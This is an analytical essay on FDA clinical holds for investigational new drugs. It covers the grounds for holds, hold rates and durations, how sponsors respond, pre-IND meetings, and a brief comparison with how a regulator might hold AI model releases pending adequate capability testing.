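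The NOAEL applies only to the material that the rats received, so an unidentified impurity can leave part of the human dose untested. Suppose the company later changes its manufacturing process, and the batch for the human trial contains 2 percent of an unidentified by-product. A 48 mg dose would then carry about 1 mg of an unknown substance. If the rats' batch contained none of it, the company has no NOAEL for that substance to use in step 1. For this reason, FDA wants sponsors to describe any differences between the drug they gave to animals and the drug they will give to people, and to discuss how those differences might affect safety.

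The 1995 guidance allows a hold over manufacturing only if reviewers identify a safety concern or lack the data to evaluate safety. Its examples include impurities, instability, unknown components, a chemical structure that is toxic or very likely to be, and a poorly characterised cell bank (the stock of cells from which a company produces a biological drug).

Some grounds for a hold are known hazards and others are gaps in knowledge, which affects the remedy. According to NIH's *Responding to a Clinical Hold*, an advice note for companies, a sponsor with impurities it has not tested for safety may need to run more studies or change its manufacturing process. More studies might show that the impurities are harmless, but changing the process can remove them without anyone learning whether they were.

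In *An Analysis of Pharmaceutical Quality Deficiencies Responsible for Clinical Holds*, Chatterjee, Yang and other FDA staff searched more than 1,000 INDs that CDER received between June 2016 and June 2021. They classified the manufacturing problems in 147 commercial and 211 research INDs that had gone on hold. The abstract doesn't break these holds down by cause, so we can't tell from it how often FDA found a hazard and how often it found too little data to rule one out. But FDA did have several hundred cases from which to learn what sponsors tend to leave out.

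### Who should have to produce the evidence

The best argument for allowing holds on the ground of insufficient information is that the sponsor can produce the evidence and FDA mostly can't. The sponsor has the drug, knows how it was made and can commission animal studies, while FDA has a file and thirty days to review it. If FDA could stop a trial only by proving danger, a sponsor might do better by testing less, because a study that nobody ran can't reveal a toxic effect. That incentive would be particularly bad when trials proceed by default, since the trial would begin while FDA was still looking for proof.

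The objection to this ground is that "sufficient" has no fixed meaning, and a cautious reviewer can always think of another study. Section 312.23 partly supports this objection, because the last item on its list of contents is any other relevant information that FDA requests and needs for its review. FDA can therefore add to the list it uses to judge whether the file is sufficient.

FDA also wrote stricter limits into some other grounds for a hold, using the words "clearly" and "materially", which the information ground does not contain. FDA can hold a late-stage trial because of its design only if the design is "clearly deficient". An incomplete investigator brochure justifies a hold only if it is "materially" incomplete because, as FDA explained in 1987, a gap in a brochure may have minimal significance.

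FDA can impose a hold for insufficient information only if the missing information is necessary to assess the risks to subjects, so it can't impose one just to find out whether the drug works. Under the 1995 guidance, a lack of data on potential effectiveness should not generally lead to a hold in Phase 1. A sponsor can also ask FDA to waive a requirement that is unnecessary or impossible to meet, and FDA may agree if the waiver would not expose subjects to a significant and unreasonable risk.

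During the 1987 rulemaking, one commenter wanted sponsors to keep submitting raw data because reviewers had only thirty days to check a sponsor's interpretation. FDA refused to require this routinely, arguing that irrelevant material could overload reviewers and weaken their oversight. That is a good reason for a regulator with a short deadline to ask for less data, but asking for less makes reviewers more dependent on what the sponsor chooses to summarise.

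The regulation did not specify whether draft reports were acceptable, so before 1995 most companies assumed they were not and spent months waiting for audited ones. This suggests that the vague standard caused delays even when reviewers were reasonable. FDA reduced these delays by stating what it did not need, without changing the legal test.

### What the hold letter must settle

The hold letter answers part of the objection, because FDA must state in it the reasons for the hold and the steps that would fix the problem. A reviewer therefore can't just write that the file is inadequate. In the example above, FDA would have to cite the unknown by-product and tell the company what to do about it, such as finding out what it is and testing it in rats, or making a batch without it.

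This also qualifies the claim that the burden falls on the sponsor. FDA has to specify what is missing and why it matters before the sponsor has to supply it. For a new IND, the reviewer must specify what is missing before day 30, because a request for more data does not by itself stop the trial from starting.

The letter is a weaker protection against repeated demands. FDA may raise new deficiencies after reading the sponsor's response, and some of these will be legitimate, since a study meant to answer one question can easily reveal another problem. The regulation requires FDA only to explain the basis for the hold. The duty to list the remedies comes from the two centres' manuals, which FDA can revise itself. Under the regulation, a trial may resume once the sponsor corrects the deficiencies or "otherwise satisfies the agency", which doesn't oblige FDA to accept its original list as final.

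Outsiders can hardly check whether FDA uses this discretion consistently, because its confidentiality rules cover even an IND's existence. Chatterjee and colleagues intended their work to support a more structured system for assessing INDs, which could help reviewers treat similar gaps alike. Publishing anonymised deficiencies from hold letters would do more to test the objection, because sponsors could then see whether FDA had asked others for the same information.

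### What an AI regulator would need

A legislature could copy the information ground into an AI law in one sentence, but the sentence would have little effect without a counterpart to section 312.23. Developers would need to know which tests to run before they filed, and the regulator would need a way to judge whether the results were adequate.

Some parts of a drug file have fairly direct counterparts in AI. A developer could identify the exact model, safeguards and tools it tested and explain how they differ from the version it plans to release. A large unexplained difference would be like an unidentified impurity, because the developer would have tested something other than the product. A regulator could hold the release for that reason without first determining how dangerous the model is.

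The starting-dose calculation has no such counterpart, because there is no accepted factor for converting a model's score on a test of, say, virology knowledge into the harm its users could cause. The information ground also requires agreement on a list of tests. Developers may agree that they should test for help with biological weapons or cyberattacks and still disagree about the tasks, the passing score and how much effort the testers should make.

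A low score is also hard to interpret, because the model may lack the capability or the testers may have failed to find the prompts and tools that would bring it out. Toxicologists can raise the dose until the animals show harm, to show that their study can detect it. AI testers could similarly test their methods on a model already known to have the capability. If they failed to find it there, their negative result on the new model would be insufficient evidence that it lacks the capability.

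An AI regulator could therefore start with a narrower ground for a hold than FDA's. It could publish its list of tests in advance and hold a release if the developer skipped one, tested a materially different model or used methods that had failed such a check. Developers could also be required to produce less of the evidence themselves than drug sponsors are. FDA can't run a three-month animal study within its thirty days, but a regulator with access to a model could run many of the missing tests itself.

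## How often holds are imposed, how long they last and how sponsors respond

CDER lets most new INDs proceed. In fiscal year 2013, which ran from October 2012 to September 2013, it received 1,410 new INDs and put 125 of them, or 8.9 percent, on hold within thirty days. Opponents of private review boards had cited a similar rate in the early 1980s, so the rate may have changed little over three decades.

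The 2013 figures come from a study by FDA staff. An interview about the study, FDA's *How do clinical holds impact drug development programs?*, explains that CDER wanted to know whether holds affect drug development, especially for rare diseases. The staff started with all 10,223 INDs that had activity that year, picked out the new ones, read the hold letters and followed each held IND for a year. Because they counted every new IND, their hold rate doesn't depend on what companies chose to announce, but it leaves out holds on trials that were already running.

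### Which INDs CDER held, and why

Companies and research sponsors (mostly universities and individual doctors) each filed about half of the new INDs. CDER placed 60 of the companies' INDs and 65 of the research sponsors' on hold, roughly 9 percent of each group's filings. The study reports rates of 4.3 and 4.6 percent because it divides by all 1,410 INDs. The similarity between the two groups is a little surprising, since companies usually have more help with paperwork than research sponsors do.

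CDER held 11.8 percent of INDs for rare diseases (25 of 211) and 8.3 percent of the others (100 of 1,199). With so few rare-disease holds, the difference could easily be due to chance. Of the 125 held INDs, 77 were for drugs that FDA had never approved for any use. The staff checked novelty only among the held INDs, so the study can't show how much more often CDER holds a novel drug than a familiar one.

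The study's summary ranks product quality as the most commonly cited reason for a hold, followed by clinical problems and then toxicology. The detailed counts, added up across rare and common diseases, make the order of the first two less clear:

| Reason | INDs held for this reason alone | INDs held at least partly for this reason |
|---|---|---|
| Product quality | 35 | 60 |
| Clinical | 34 | 67 |
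| Toxicology | 17 | 39 |

Another 39 INDs had more than one kind of problem. Product quality ranks first by one IND in the first column and second in the other, so the safest reading is that quality and clinical problems were about equally common and toxicology problems were rarer.

Many of the quality problems were missing or inadequate documentation. In 22 of the 60 cases, the sponsor had not supplied proper certificates of analysis, which report the test results for a batch of the drug or its ingredients. Seven applications lacked all or most of the manufacturing section, and two had no description of what was in the placebo.

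In 62 of the 67 cases involving clinical problems, CDER objected to missing safeguards, such as rules for choosing patients, recording side effects, or deciding when to stop dosing a patient or end the whole study, rather than to harm already seen in people. In the other five, the drug or its class had a known safety problem that the protocol did not address. Most of the toxicology holds involved inadequate animal studies, and about a third involved a toxic effect in animals that ruled out giving the drug to people for the time being.

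At the filing stage, FDA more often finds that something is missing than that the drug has already done harm. These holds can still protect people, because a trial with no rule for stopping can injure participants even if the drug hasn't caused harm before.

A second FDA review covered only cancer drugs. *Is the FDA Pressing Pause on More Cancer Trials?* (2024), Awesome Capital's repost of a Medscape article, reports that FDA placed holds on 75 of the 956 products whose INDs it received between 2014 and 2017, or 7.8 percent. About two thirds of those holds came before a Phase 1 trial had begun, usually over safety, the starting dose, the plan for raising the dose, or the rules for who could enrol. FDA most often held first-in-human trials and trials from companies with little experience. It is reassuring that the two reviews found similar percentages, but the cancer review also counted holds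 on later trials. Only about 5 percent of the cancer products were put on hold before Phase 1.

### Why the yearly totals disagree

CDER's total holds have risen since then. The trade publication Pink Sheet's *Gene And Cell Therapy Clinical Holds Decline* (2023) reports 380 CDER holds in fiscal 2022, 259 full and 121 partial. The total was 234 in 2018 and 198 in 2012, the lowest year in the series. These totals appear to cover holds at every stage of development, which would explain why the 2012 total is well above the 125 holds on new INDs a year later.

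The earlier *US FDA Tweaks IND Clinical Hold Policy As Number Of Holds Rises* (2018), also from Pink Sheet, seems to contradict this series. It reports 540 holds in fiscal 2017 (360 full and 180 partial), up from 398 in fiscal 2014. FDA is unlikely to have cut its holds by more than half in a single year, so the two articles' counts must cover different things.

The higher figure counts hold letters, and one hold can produce several because the FDA sends another letter if it keeps a hold in place or replaces a full hold with a partial one.

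The letters may also include CBER's. In calendar year 2018, CBER imposed 147 holds on cell and gene therapies. Its holds on other products peaked at 95, in 2020. Adding 147 and at most another 95 to CDER's 234 for 2018 gives an agency total of between 381 and 476, which closes much but not all of the gap with 540. The most likely explanation, inferred from these numbers, is that the 2018 article counts letters from both centres, including repeat letters.

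The Wall Street Journal's count is higher still. *FDA pauses studies of experimental drugs more often than it used to*, the Genetic Literacy Project's excerpt from the newspaper's report, gives an average of 664 holds a year from 2017 to 2021, up from 557 in the previous five years, and 747 in 2022 by mid-December. The CDER and CBER totals for 2022 in Pink Sheet add up to only 495. Repeat letters could again account for part of the difference, as could holds on expanded access to unapproved drugs. Jarow, Lemery and colleagues examined ten years of expanded access requests that CDER had denied or not allowed to proceed, and a broad search of FDA's records might include these too.

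The Journal's figures are still useful for the trend, provided the newspaper counted the same way each year. Awesome Capital reports that the Journal found holds rose by 66 percent from 2014 to 2021, while applications rose by 43 percent. Holds per application therefore rose by about 16 percent. Most of the increase in holds reflects the larger number of drugs that companies want to test.

Any rate calculated from these totals depends on the choice of denominator. CDER received 1,564 new INDs in 2015, according to FDA's *CDER Drug and Non-Biosimilar Biologic IND Receipts*. It received 1,855 in 2024 and 1,960 in 2025, according to the FDA tables for those years. All of the growth over the decade came from companies, whose filings rose from 799 to 1,210, while research filings fell from 765 to 750.

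FDA's *CDER Drug and Non-Biosimilar Biologic INDs with Activity* reports 15,124 INDs on which anything happened in 2025. Dividing CDER's 380 holds by that total would imply about 2.5 holds a year per 100 active INDs, though this is only a rough guide because the two figures cover different years. Dividing the Journal's 747 holds by the roughly 1,900 new INDs gives almost 40 percent, which is badly wrong as a hold rate because many of the holds fall on INDs filed in earlier years and some belong to CBER.

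"New IND" has more than one meaning. The receipts tables leave out expanded access and biosimilars (near-copies of biological drugs already on the market). FDA's *2023 OND Annual Report* (2024), from the CDER office that reviews new drugs, says the office reviewed the safety of more than 3,500 new INDs in 2023, almost twice the number received in 2024 under the receipts tables' narrower definition. Neither the receipts tables nor the activity table counts holds, so they can't show whether CDER's rise continued after 2022.

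### The fall at CBER

By contrast, CBER's holds on cell and gene therapies fell from 147 in 2018 to 70 in 2022, and its holds on other products fell from 95 in 2020 to 45 in 2022. In the part of 2023 that Pink Sheet covers, CBER imposed 65 holds, 40 of them on cell and gene therapies.

The share of INDs on hold fell even faster. *FDA official offers insights on clinical holds, use of AI at CBER* (2024), from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, gives 26 percent for fiscal 2021, 22 percent for 2022, 13 percent for 2023 and 8.4 percent for the first three quarters of 2024. The CBER official who presented these figures credited earlier talks with sponsors, better staff training and new procedures for imposing holds.

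CBER's hold rate fell in three years from about a quarter of its INDs to a rate close to CDER's in 2013. Proposed biological drugs can't have become three times safer in that time. A hold rate therefore depends on how an agency handles problems at least as much as on how many dangerous trials sponsors propose. For the same reason, CDER's rising total is poor evidence that new drugs are becoming riskier.

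### How long a hold lasts

Of the 125 INDs that CDER put on hold in fiscal 2013, 64 (51 percent) became active within a year of the hold. The other 61 stayed on hold or their sponsors withdrew them. For the 64, the median time to release was 111 days, with a range of 32 to 341 days.

The median delay of 111 days understates the wait a sponsor with a new hold should expect, because it covers only the 64 of 125 held INDs that became active within the year. By day 111, only about a quarter of all 125 had become active. The median for all 125 is the wait of the 63rd IND to become active, which was almost the last of the 64. The typical held IND therefore waited much longer than 111 days, possibly as long as eleven months.

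Of the INDs placed on hold, 19 of the 25 for rare diseases had become active within a year, compared with 45 of the 100 others. A difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance, even with small numbers, but the reason isn't clear. Sponsors of rare-disease drugs may be more determined to continue, or reviewers may accept more risk where patients have few other treatments.

Part of the delay comes from FDA having up to thirty days to send the hold letter and up to thirty more to answer a complete response. If FDA took all thirty days to answer in a typical released case, the sponsor spent the other 81 of the 111 days waiting for the letter and preparing its response. Some sponsors need several attempts to get a hold lifted, and Marc Scheineson, a lawyer and former FDA associate commissioner, told Pink Sheet that some trials never come off hold, even after three, four or five rounds of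 questions.

Studies of publicly announced holds give more detail on causes. *Clinical Holds in Early Oncology Drug Development* (Snyder, De Alwis and colleagues, 2022) reports 39 disclosed holds on cancer drugs from 2016 to 2021. The 29 holds over toxicity took a median of 74 days to resolve, and the seven over manufacturing took a median of 108 days. Seven cases are too few to establish that manufacturing holds generally last longer, but the difference is plausible because a sponsor can often meet a safety concern by changing the protocol, while a manufacturing problem may require a new batch.

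Holds on cell and gene therapies seem to last longer. Awesome Capital describes a 2023 study of 33 such holds, announced between January 2020 and December 2022. They lasted 6.2 months on average, and a few lasted more than 19 months. By the end of the study, the FDA had lifted 80 percent of them.

These 33 holds are a small and unrepresentative sample. CBER imposed 70 holds on cell and gene therapies in 2022 alone, so most never became public. The announced ones come mainly from listed companies, which have investors to inform and usually more money to spend on fixing the problem. This may partly explain why 80 percent of these holds were released, against 51 percent in the CDER study, although the two studies also followed their holds for different lengths of time.

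Holds vary widely in length. Pink Sheet lists a gene therapy from Sarepta that came off hold after two months, one from Astellas that took about seven, and one from bluebird bio that spent a year on partial hold. FDA allowed trials of an Inhibikase drug to resume in Parkinson's disease about two months before trials in a related disorder. One hold can therefore have two end dates, which makes averages harder to interpret.

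### What sponsors do to get a hold lifted

Sponsors can resolve a hold fastest when they only need to send FDA something that already exists. A sponsor that forgot a certificate of analysis, for example, may have it on file or be able to get it from the manufacturer. FDA's staff concluded from the 2013 study that sponsors could avoid many holds by following the published guidance, and the number of missing documents supports that conclusion.

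Other sponsors change the trial. FDA required a protocol change in at least half of the cell and gene therapy holds that it lifted. In December 2023, FDA stopped Iovance's lung cancer trial after a patient died, possibly because of the drugs that prepared the patient's body for the treatment. According to the company, FDA lifted the hold the following March, once Iovance had added safety measures and monitoring.

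A sponsor can also show that the suspected danger doesn't come from its drug. In October 2023, FDA stopped new enrolment in Innate Pharma's lymphoma trials after a patient died of a severe immune reaction. Patients who were benefiting could stay on the drug if they gave consent again. FDA lifted the hold in January, and Innate said that it and FDA had concluded that the drug did not cause the death. The same approach can work before a first trial, when a sponsor uses data to argue that a toxic effect in animals had another cause.

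If neither data nor argument is enough, the sponsor has to do new work, such as another animal study or a change in manufacturing. NIH advises companies to discuss their plan with FDA's lead reviewer before carrying it out. Otherwise, a company could spend months on a study that doesn't resolve FDA's concern. If the trial is already under way, NIH also tells companies to find out immediately whether enrolled patients can keep taking the drug, and to work out which ethics committees, trial sites and partners they must inform. A company may still be paying investigators and facilities during a hold, which can use up a small firm's money even while nobody is receiving the drug.

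Some sponsors stop developing a drug after a hold. Gilead's cancer drug magrolimab went on partial hold in January 2022, which FDA lifted three months later. In February 2024, Gilead ended a Phase 3 trial in acute myeloid leukaemia, and FDA put all studies of the drug in that disease and a related group of blood disorders on hold. The data showed that the combination with magrolimab did not work and that patients faced a higher risk of death. Gilead then stopped developing the drug for blood cancers. The data alone gave the company ample reason to stop, so the hold should not be blamed for the decision.

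This makes the 61 INDs that did not become active within a year hard to judge. The holds worked as intended if the drugs were dangerous, but patients may have lost a useful treatment if the sponsors ran out of money while repeating a study. The 2013 study counts both outcomes the same way.

### How much delay comes from the wait and how much from holds

FDA staff concluded in a study that the review of new INDs does not substantially delay most applications. This is right about holds but leaves out the thirty days that nearly every sponsor has to wait. The study's counts allow a rough comparison between the delay caused by holds and the delay caused by the thirty-day wait.

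The calculation below assumes that every sponsor waited the full thirty days, that each IND released within a year spent the median of 111 days on hold, and that the other 61 spent the whole year on hold. An "IND-day" is one day of delay for one IND.

| Source of delay | Calculation | IND-days | Average per new IND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thirty-day wait | 1,410 × 30 | 42,300 | 30.0 days |
| Holds lifted within a year | 64 × 111 | 7,104 | 5.0 days |
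| Holds not lifted within a year | 61 × 365 | 22,265 | 15.8 days |

On these assumptions, the wait caused about 59 percent of the delay and holds about 41 percent. Every sponsor lost a month to the wait, but holds fell on only 125 of them, who lost an average of almost eight more months within the first year.

The second row is approximate because an exact total requires the mean, and the study gives only the median and the range. For 64 INDs with a median of 111 days and a range of 32 to 341 days, the true total must lie between about 4,900 and 14,200 IND-days. Even if it were 14,200, the wait would still have caused more delay than the holds did in their first year.

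The third row is less certain because it overstates the delay for any IND that the sponsor withdrew early and leaves out any delay after the first year. If those 61 INDs stayed on hold for another seven months on average, the total delay from holds would equal the delay from the thirty-day wait.

The first row probably overstates the delay caused by the wait, because sponsors can use the month to obtain approval from an institutional review board, sign contracts with hospitals and train staff. If half of them needed the thirty days for this work anyway, the wait added only 21,150 IND-days of delay, less than the 29,369 from holds. Whether the wait or the holds caused more delay depends on how many sponsors were ready to give the drug on the day they filed, which the study didn't measure.

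The calculation still helps in judging proposals to speed up the process. Cutting the wait from thirty days to twenty would have saved up to 14,100 IND-days, about twice the estimated delay from all the holds that FDA lifted within a year. But reviewers with less time might impose more holds because they hadn't finished reading the applications, and each hold that lasted a year would cancel out the ten days saved for each of about 36 other sponsors. Getting sponsors to file complete applications wouldn't create that risk, though it would help fewer of them.

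### The cases missing from the data

The 2013 study counts 1,285 new INDs that CDER didn't hold, but it doesn't separate sponsors whose original plan was acceptable from those who changed a dangerous plan after a call from the FDA.

The 1,285 could also include some INDs that nobody finished reviewing in time. A low hold rate could therefore reflect good applications, effective negotiation or missed problems, and we can't tell from the count alone how much each contributes.

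The delay calculation also leaves out applications that companies filed late or never filed because they expected a hold. Such a company may do another animal study first, drop the drug or run its first trial in another country. Some of these decisions protect people from a bad trial, while others delay a good drug or stop it from being developed. The calculated delay could be far too low if the prospect of a hold deters many sponsors or makes them file months later.

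The largest gap in the evidence is whether holds prevent harm. No experiment has compared trials that FDA could hold with similar trials that it could not. Comparing injuries in held and unheld trials wouldn't settle the question, because FDA holds the ones that look more dangerous. If a trial resumes after a hold and nobody is hurt, the new safeguards may have worked, or the original plan may have been safe.

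FDA could get closer to an answer with its own records. Review divisions probably differ in how readily they impose holds, and if two of them treated similar drugs differently, researchers could compare what happened to the subjects in each division's trials. They would need to know how many people were seriously harmed in the trials that CDER allowed to proceed, but the 2013 study followed only the INDs that CDER put on hold.

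## Meetings and negotiation before and during the thirty days

FDA and a sponsor can settle a problem without a clinical hold by discussing the planned trial in a pre-IND meeting before the sponsor files its application, or by exchanging questions and answers while FDA reviews it.

### The pre-IND meeting

The meeting is optional. The sponsor asks for it in writing, proposes a format and lists its questions. In its guidance on formal meetings, FDA (2026) recommends no more than ten questions, counting sub-questions, and tells sponsors to check its published material for answers first. According to BIO (2025), the trade association for biotechnology companies, FDA may refuse a meeting if its guidance already covers the questions.

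The sponsor's questions usually concern the animal studies, the design of the first trial, and manufacturing. For example, a company might ask whether FDA agrees that a four-week study in rats and monkeys would support two weeks of dosing in people. NIH (2023) warns that FDA usually accepts only one pre-IND meeting per product and use, so a company that forgets a question can't count on a second. It can ask for a shorter follow-up meeting on a narrow point, such as the protocol for one animal study.

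The timetable comes from the agreements in which drug companies pay FDA fees and FDA commits to deadlines. The current one is FDA's *PDUFA Reauthorization Performance Goals and Procedures Fiscal Years 2023 Through 2027*. Suppose a company requests a pre-IND meeting on 1 March:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 22 March | FDA's deadline (21 days) for granting or refusing the meeting |
| 31 March | The company's deadline for the briefing package, 30 days before the meeting |
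| 30 April | FDA's deadline (60 days) for holding the meeting or replying in writing |

If FDA takes all 21 days to answer, the company has only nine days left to submit a package with all its questions and supporting data. BIO therefore advises companies to draft the package before requesting the meeting.

FDA's staff have the company's package for a month before the pre-IND meeting, so some of them may know the drug well by the time the thirty-day review begins. But the package contains much less than an IND, and the company may not have finished the animal studies. Meeting early can save the company from paying for the wrong study, but it gives FDA less data to comment on.

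For very novel products, FDA offers an even earlier consultation called an INTERACT meeting. A company might use it to ask which animal species to test when no existing guidance covers its type of drug. The company must already have chosen a specific product or a strategy for deriving one, and it can't have an INTERACT meeting after a pre-IND meeting.

Since the fifth fee agreement, FDA has also been able to answer pre-IND questions in writing without meeting the sponsor. FDA still calls this a formal meeting, so the more than 4,000 formal meetings it reported for fiscal 2023 probably include many written replies. A written reply is fine for a simple question, but if FDA misunderstands what the sponsor is asking, the sponsor can't correct it immediately. BIO also complains that FDA typically doesn't explain in detail why it has replaced a requested meeting with a written reply. The sponsor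 may ask FDA to reconsider, but FDA may decline.

FDA's record on the deadlines is mixed. At a public workshop in July 2024, it reported that it had met 6 of its 14 goals for meetings in fiscal 2023, and its final data showed that it had met 11 of 22. FDA's staff said they had missed several goals by only a few percentage points. These goals cover meetings throughout a drug's development, so they don't show how punctual FDA is with pre-IND meetings in particular.

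Sponsors also make the process harder. Eastern Research Group's *PDUFA VI IND Communications Assessment* (2020), an independent review that FDA commissioned, examined 147 commercial INDs over the year to July 2019. Only about half of sponsors' meeting requests contained every required item, and 39 of 216 briefing packages arrived late. Most of these companies were well past their first trial, so newcomers seem unlikely to do better.

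### How far the advice binds FDA

Advice from a pre-IND meeting doesn't bind FDA, because under section 10.85 of its procedural regulations, an employee's informal advice represents only that person's best judgement at the time. BIO tells sponsors that early advice is the most useful for shaping a programme but may change as the programme develops.

FDA has good reason to keep its freedom to depart from advice it gave at a meeting. If an FDA toxicologist approves a plan for a rat study and the rats then develop liver damage, FDA can't let the earlier approval decide whether the trial is safe. It is harder to defend a reviewer who rejects a study design that a colleague accepted at the meeting on the same evidence. The sponsor has spent money relying on the first answer and has no right to hold FDA to it.

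Sponsors seem to have more trouble when they ignore FDA's advice. Rose and Ceres, consultants who help companies prepare INDs, write in *How To Ace Your FDA IND Submission* that clinical holds often result from issues FDA had already discussed with the sponsor at the pre-IND stage. They give no figures. If they are right, a meeting can identify a problem without preventing the hold, because the sponsor still has to act on the advice.

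### Inside the review

Once the IND arrives, a regulatory project manager assembles the review team and becomes the sponsor's main contact. Rose and Ceres write that a typical team consists of a chemist, a toxicologist, a clinician, a statistician and a specialist in how the body processes drugs. Device experts may join them.

The reviewers send information requests when something is missing or unclear. Eastern Research Group counted 647 requests in its sample, an average of 4.4 per IND over the year, with significantly more for INDs in Phase 1. About a quarter of the requests gave a date for the reply, on average seven days away. The sample includes older INDs, so it doesn't show how many requests a sponsor should expect in the first thirty days.

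The month can still be tight. If CBER sends a request on its target date, day 21, and the sponsor takes seven days to answer, the reply arrives on day 28, when the review team's recommendation is already due. Rose and Ceres sensibly advise sponsors to keep their experts available throughout the month.

A sponsor may have to resolve a problem without being told its details. Many INDs refer to a master file, a confidential dossier that a supplier gives FDA about a material or process it provides. If the dossier is inadequate, FDA instructs CBER's staff to tell the supplier the details but the sponsor only the general subject. The supplier then has to correct the file and send the sponsor a signed letter confirming this, which the sponsor has to forward to FDA. A sponsor that learns of the problem on day 21 has nine days to complete this process, and much of the work is outside its control.

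When staff call about a possible hold, the sponsor can send a missing document, lower the dose, add a blood test or explain why the reviewers' concern is mistaken. CBER's procedures described the issues for discussion as "resolvable" until January 2026, when FDA deleted the word. The change suggests that FDA wants staff to raise serious problems even when they doubt the sponsor can fix them in time.

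Discussion is much more restricted once FDA has imposed the hold. CBER may offer the sponsor a call about a complex hold letter, but only to clarify the deficiencies, not to discuss new data or test methods. The sponsor can still request another formal meeting about how to answer the hold. But it has a strong reason to make its case before day 30, while a phone call may still be enough to change the outcome.

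How the thirty days end is less clear. Rose and Ceres, unlike the UNC guide, say that sponsors typically get a call or email and then a "safe to proceed" letter. Practice may vary between FDA divisions. The law doesn't require the letter, but a sponsor that receives one knows that the FDA has finished its review.

### Withdrawing before day 30

A sponsor that can't fix a problem in time can withdraw the IND before FDA imposes a hold. The sponsor can then do the missing work and file again, which starts a new thirty-day review.

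Withdrawing and refiling has a considerable legal advantage over a hold. If FDA does not respond within thirty days of the new filing, the trial may begin, whereas a trial on hold stays blocked if FDA does not respond to the sponsor's reply. A sponsor that withdraws also avoids waiting up to thirty days for a hold letter and arguing over whether its response is complete.

However, a sponsor that withdraws gives up that letter, along with the written reasons and the list of steps that would satisfy FDA. Withdrawal therefore makes most sense when the sponsor already knows what is wrong, for example that it needs to repeat a rat study. A sponsor that doesn't understand FDA's objection may be better off with the hold.

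An IND that a sponsor withdraws on day 28 doesn't count as a hold, because FDA never issued an order. Two review divisions could stop the same number of dangerous trials and report different hold rates if one of them warned sponsors early enough for them to withdraw.

### Whether early meetings save time

Pariser, then CDER's associate director for rare diseases, reported in 2013 that new drugs approved from 2010 to 2012 had spent, on average, over three years less in clinical development if their sponsors had held a pre-IND meeting. For rare-disease drugs, the average difference was six years, so those with a meeting took about half as long as those without one.

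Fewer holds could explain only a small part of a three-year difference. By the previous section's estimates, holds delay the average new IND by about 21 days in the first year. Even if pre-IND meetings prevented every hold, that would explain only about 2 percent of the difference. The rest would have to come from better-planned trials later, or from differences between the drugs and sponsors being compared.

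Sponsors that request meetings may have more money, more experience or more confidence in their drug than those that don't. The bias could also be in the opposite direction, since a sponsor with an unusually difficult drug has more to ask. Pariser acknowledged that many factors affect the speed of development but didn't report adjusting for any of them.

FDA compared drugs approved in the same three years, which creates a further problem because the slower ones must have entered trials earlier. A drug approved in 2011 after fourteen years of trials entered them in 1997, the year Congress renewed the fee programme with FDA's first deadlines for meetings. One that took six years entered trials in 2005. If pre-IND meetings became more common between those years, the faster drugs would be more likely to have had one even if the meetings saved no time. Comparing drugs that entered trials in the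 same year would remove this bias.

The FDA's sample also leaves out every drug that failed. A meeting that led a company to drop a hopeless drug would have been very useful, but it couldn't improve the average for approved drugs.

Other statistics on early advice have similar weaknesses. Pharmaceutical Executive, a trade magazine, reports that 49 of 132 marketing applications filed with the FDA between 2008 and 2012 followed a pre-IND meeting, with a median clinical development time of 6.4 years. It also cites a European study in which regulators approved 85 percent of applications from companies that had sought and followed scientific advice, against 41 percent of applications from those that had not sought it. This comparison leaves out companies that sought advice and ignored it. Companies able to follow the regulator's advice may have had better drugs or more money to begin with.

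It is even less certain whether the meetings reduce holds. FDA's *OTP Pre-IND Meetings*, a page from its cell and gene therapy office, tells sponsors that a meeting can reduce the risk of a hold. This is plausible, because a reviewer can identify a missing animal study months before its absence would stop a trial. But FDA offers this as advice, without giving hold rates for sponsors with and without meetings. A useful study would compare first-time sponsors who had meetings with those who didn't, among similar drugs in the same review division, and count withdrawals as well as holds.

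### Early help or informal leverage

The favourable reading of these exchanges is that they make a thirty-day deadline workable. FDA warns sponsors about problems before they file, then uses the month to check whether they have acted on the warnings and to resolve what remains. Formal holds can stay rare because sponsors correct most defects without one. The Eastern Research Group assessment offers some support, since both sponsors and reviewers considered the formal meeting process an effective way to settle substantive questions. RAPS reported that the consultants found communication generally clear and collaborative, though staff shortages and heavy workloads hindered it. Sponsors may have given favourable survey answers because they would later need the agency's approval.

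CBER's falling hold rate also fits this reading, and one of its officials partly credited earlier talks with sponsors. The day-21 target can't explain much of the fall, because CBER added it to its manual in December 2023, after most of the fall had happened. Staff may have started sending requests sooner even before then.

On the less favourable reading, sponsors agree to changes because FDA can stop their trials. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, argues in *Reputation and Power* (2010), a history of FDA drug regulation, that the agency's influence extends far beyond its formal orders. Companies need its permission to sell their products, so they try to anticipate what its officials want. FDA has also shaped the concepts that companies and scientists use to plan research, including the three phases of trials. On this account, a reviewer's suggestion can strongly influence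 a sponsor that is legally free to ignore it.

A sponsor might give in to a reviewer even when it expects to win the argument. Suppose a reviewer asks on day 22 for a lower starting dose, which would add two weeks to the trial. The sponsor thinks its data support the original dose and puts the chance of a hold at one in four if it refuses. The median hold that CDER lifted within a year lasted 111 days, so refusing carries an expected delay of about 28 days. That is twice the delay from accepting the lower dose, so the sponsor should accept it.

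That may still be good for the people taking the drug, because the reviewer could be right, but nobody else can easily find out whether the reviewer is right. If FDA had imposed a hold, it would have had to give written reasons, and the company could have disputed them. A company that agrees by telephone has nothing to appeal, and outsiders see an ordinary trial with a lower dose.

The manuals limit what one reviewer can demand by requiring a more senior colleague to agree with the concern or join the discussion. FDA also requires a CDER team leader who disagrees with a reviewer's recommendation to file a separate review explaining why. Both centres keep records of their discussions with sponsors, so FDA has an internal account of the bargaining that the public doesn't have.

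Sponsors' advisers describe a relationship with FDA that few companies would want to damage. BIO calls the project manager perhaps the most important FDA contact for a sponsor, and Rose and Ceres remind small companies that the IND may begin years of dealings with the agency. FDA's answers to questions from small businesses list "early interactions/negotiations" among the benefits of a pre-IND meeting. But BIO's main complaint is that its members get too little of FDA's time. It wants more live meetings and clearer answers, which suggests that companies don't mostly experience these meetings as a way for FDA to extract concessions. Still, a trade association has reasons to be tactful about its members' regulator, so the fact that BIO doesn't complain about pressure is weak evidence that there is none.

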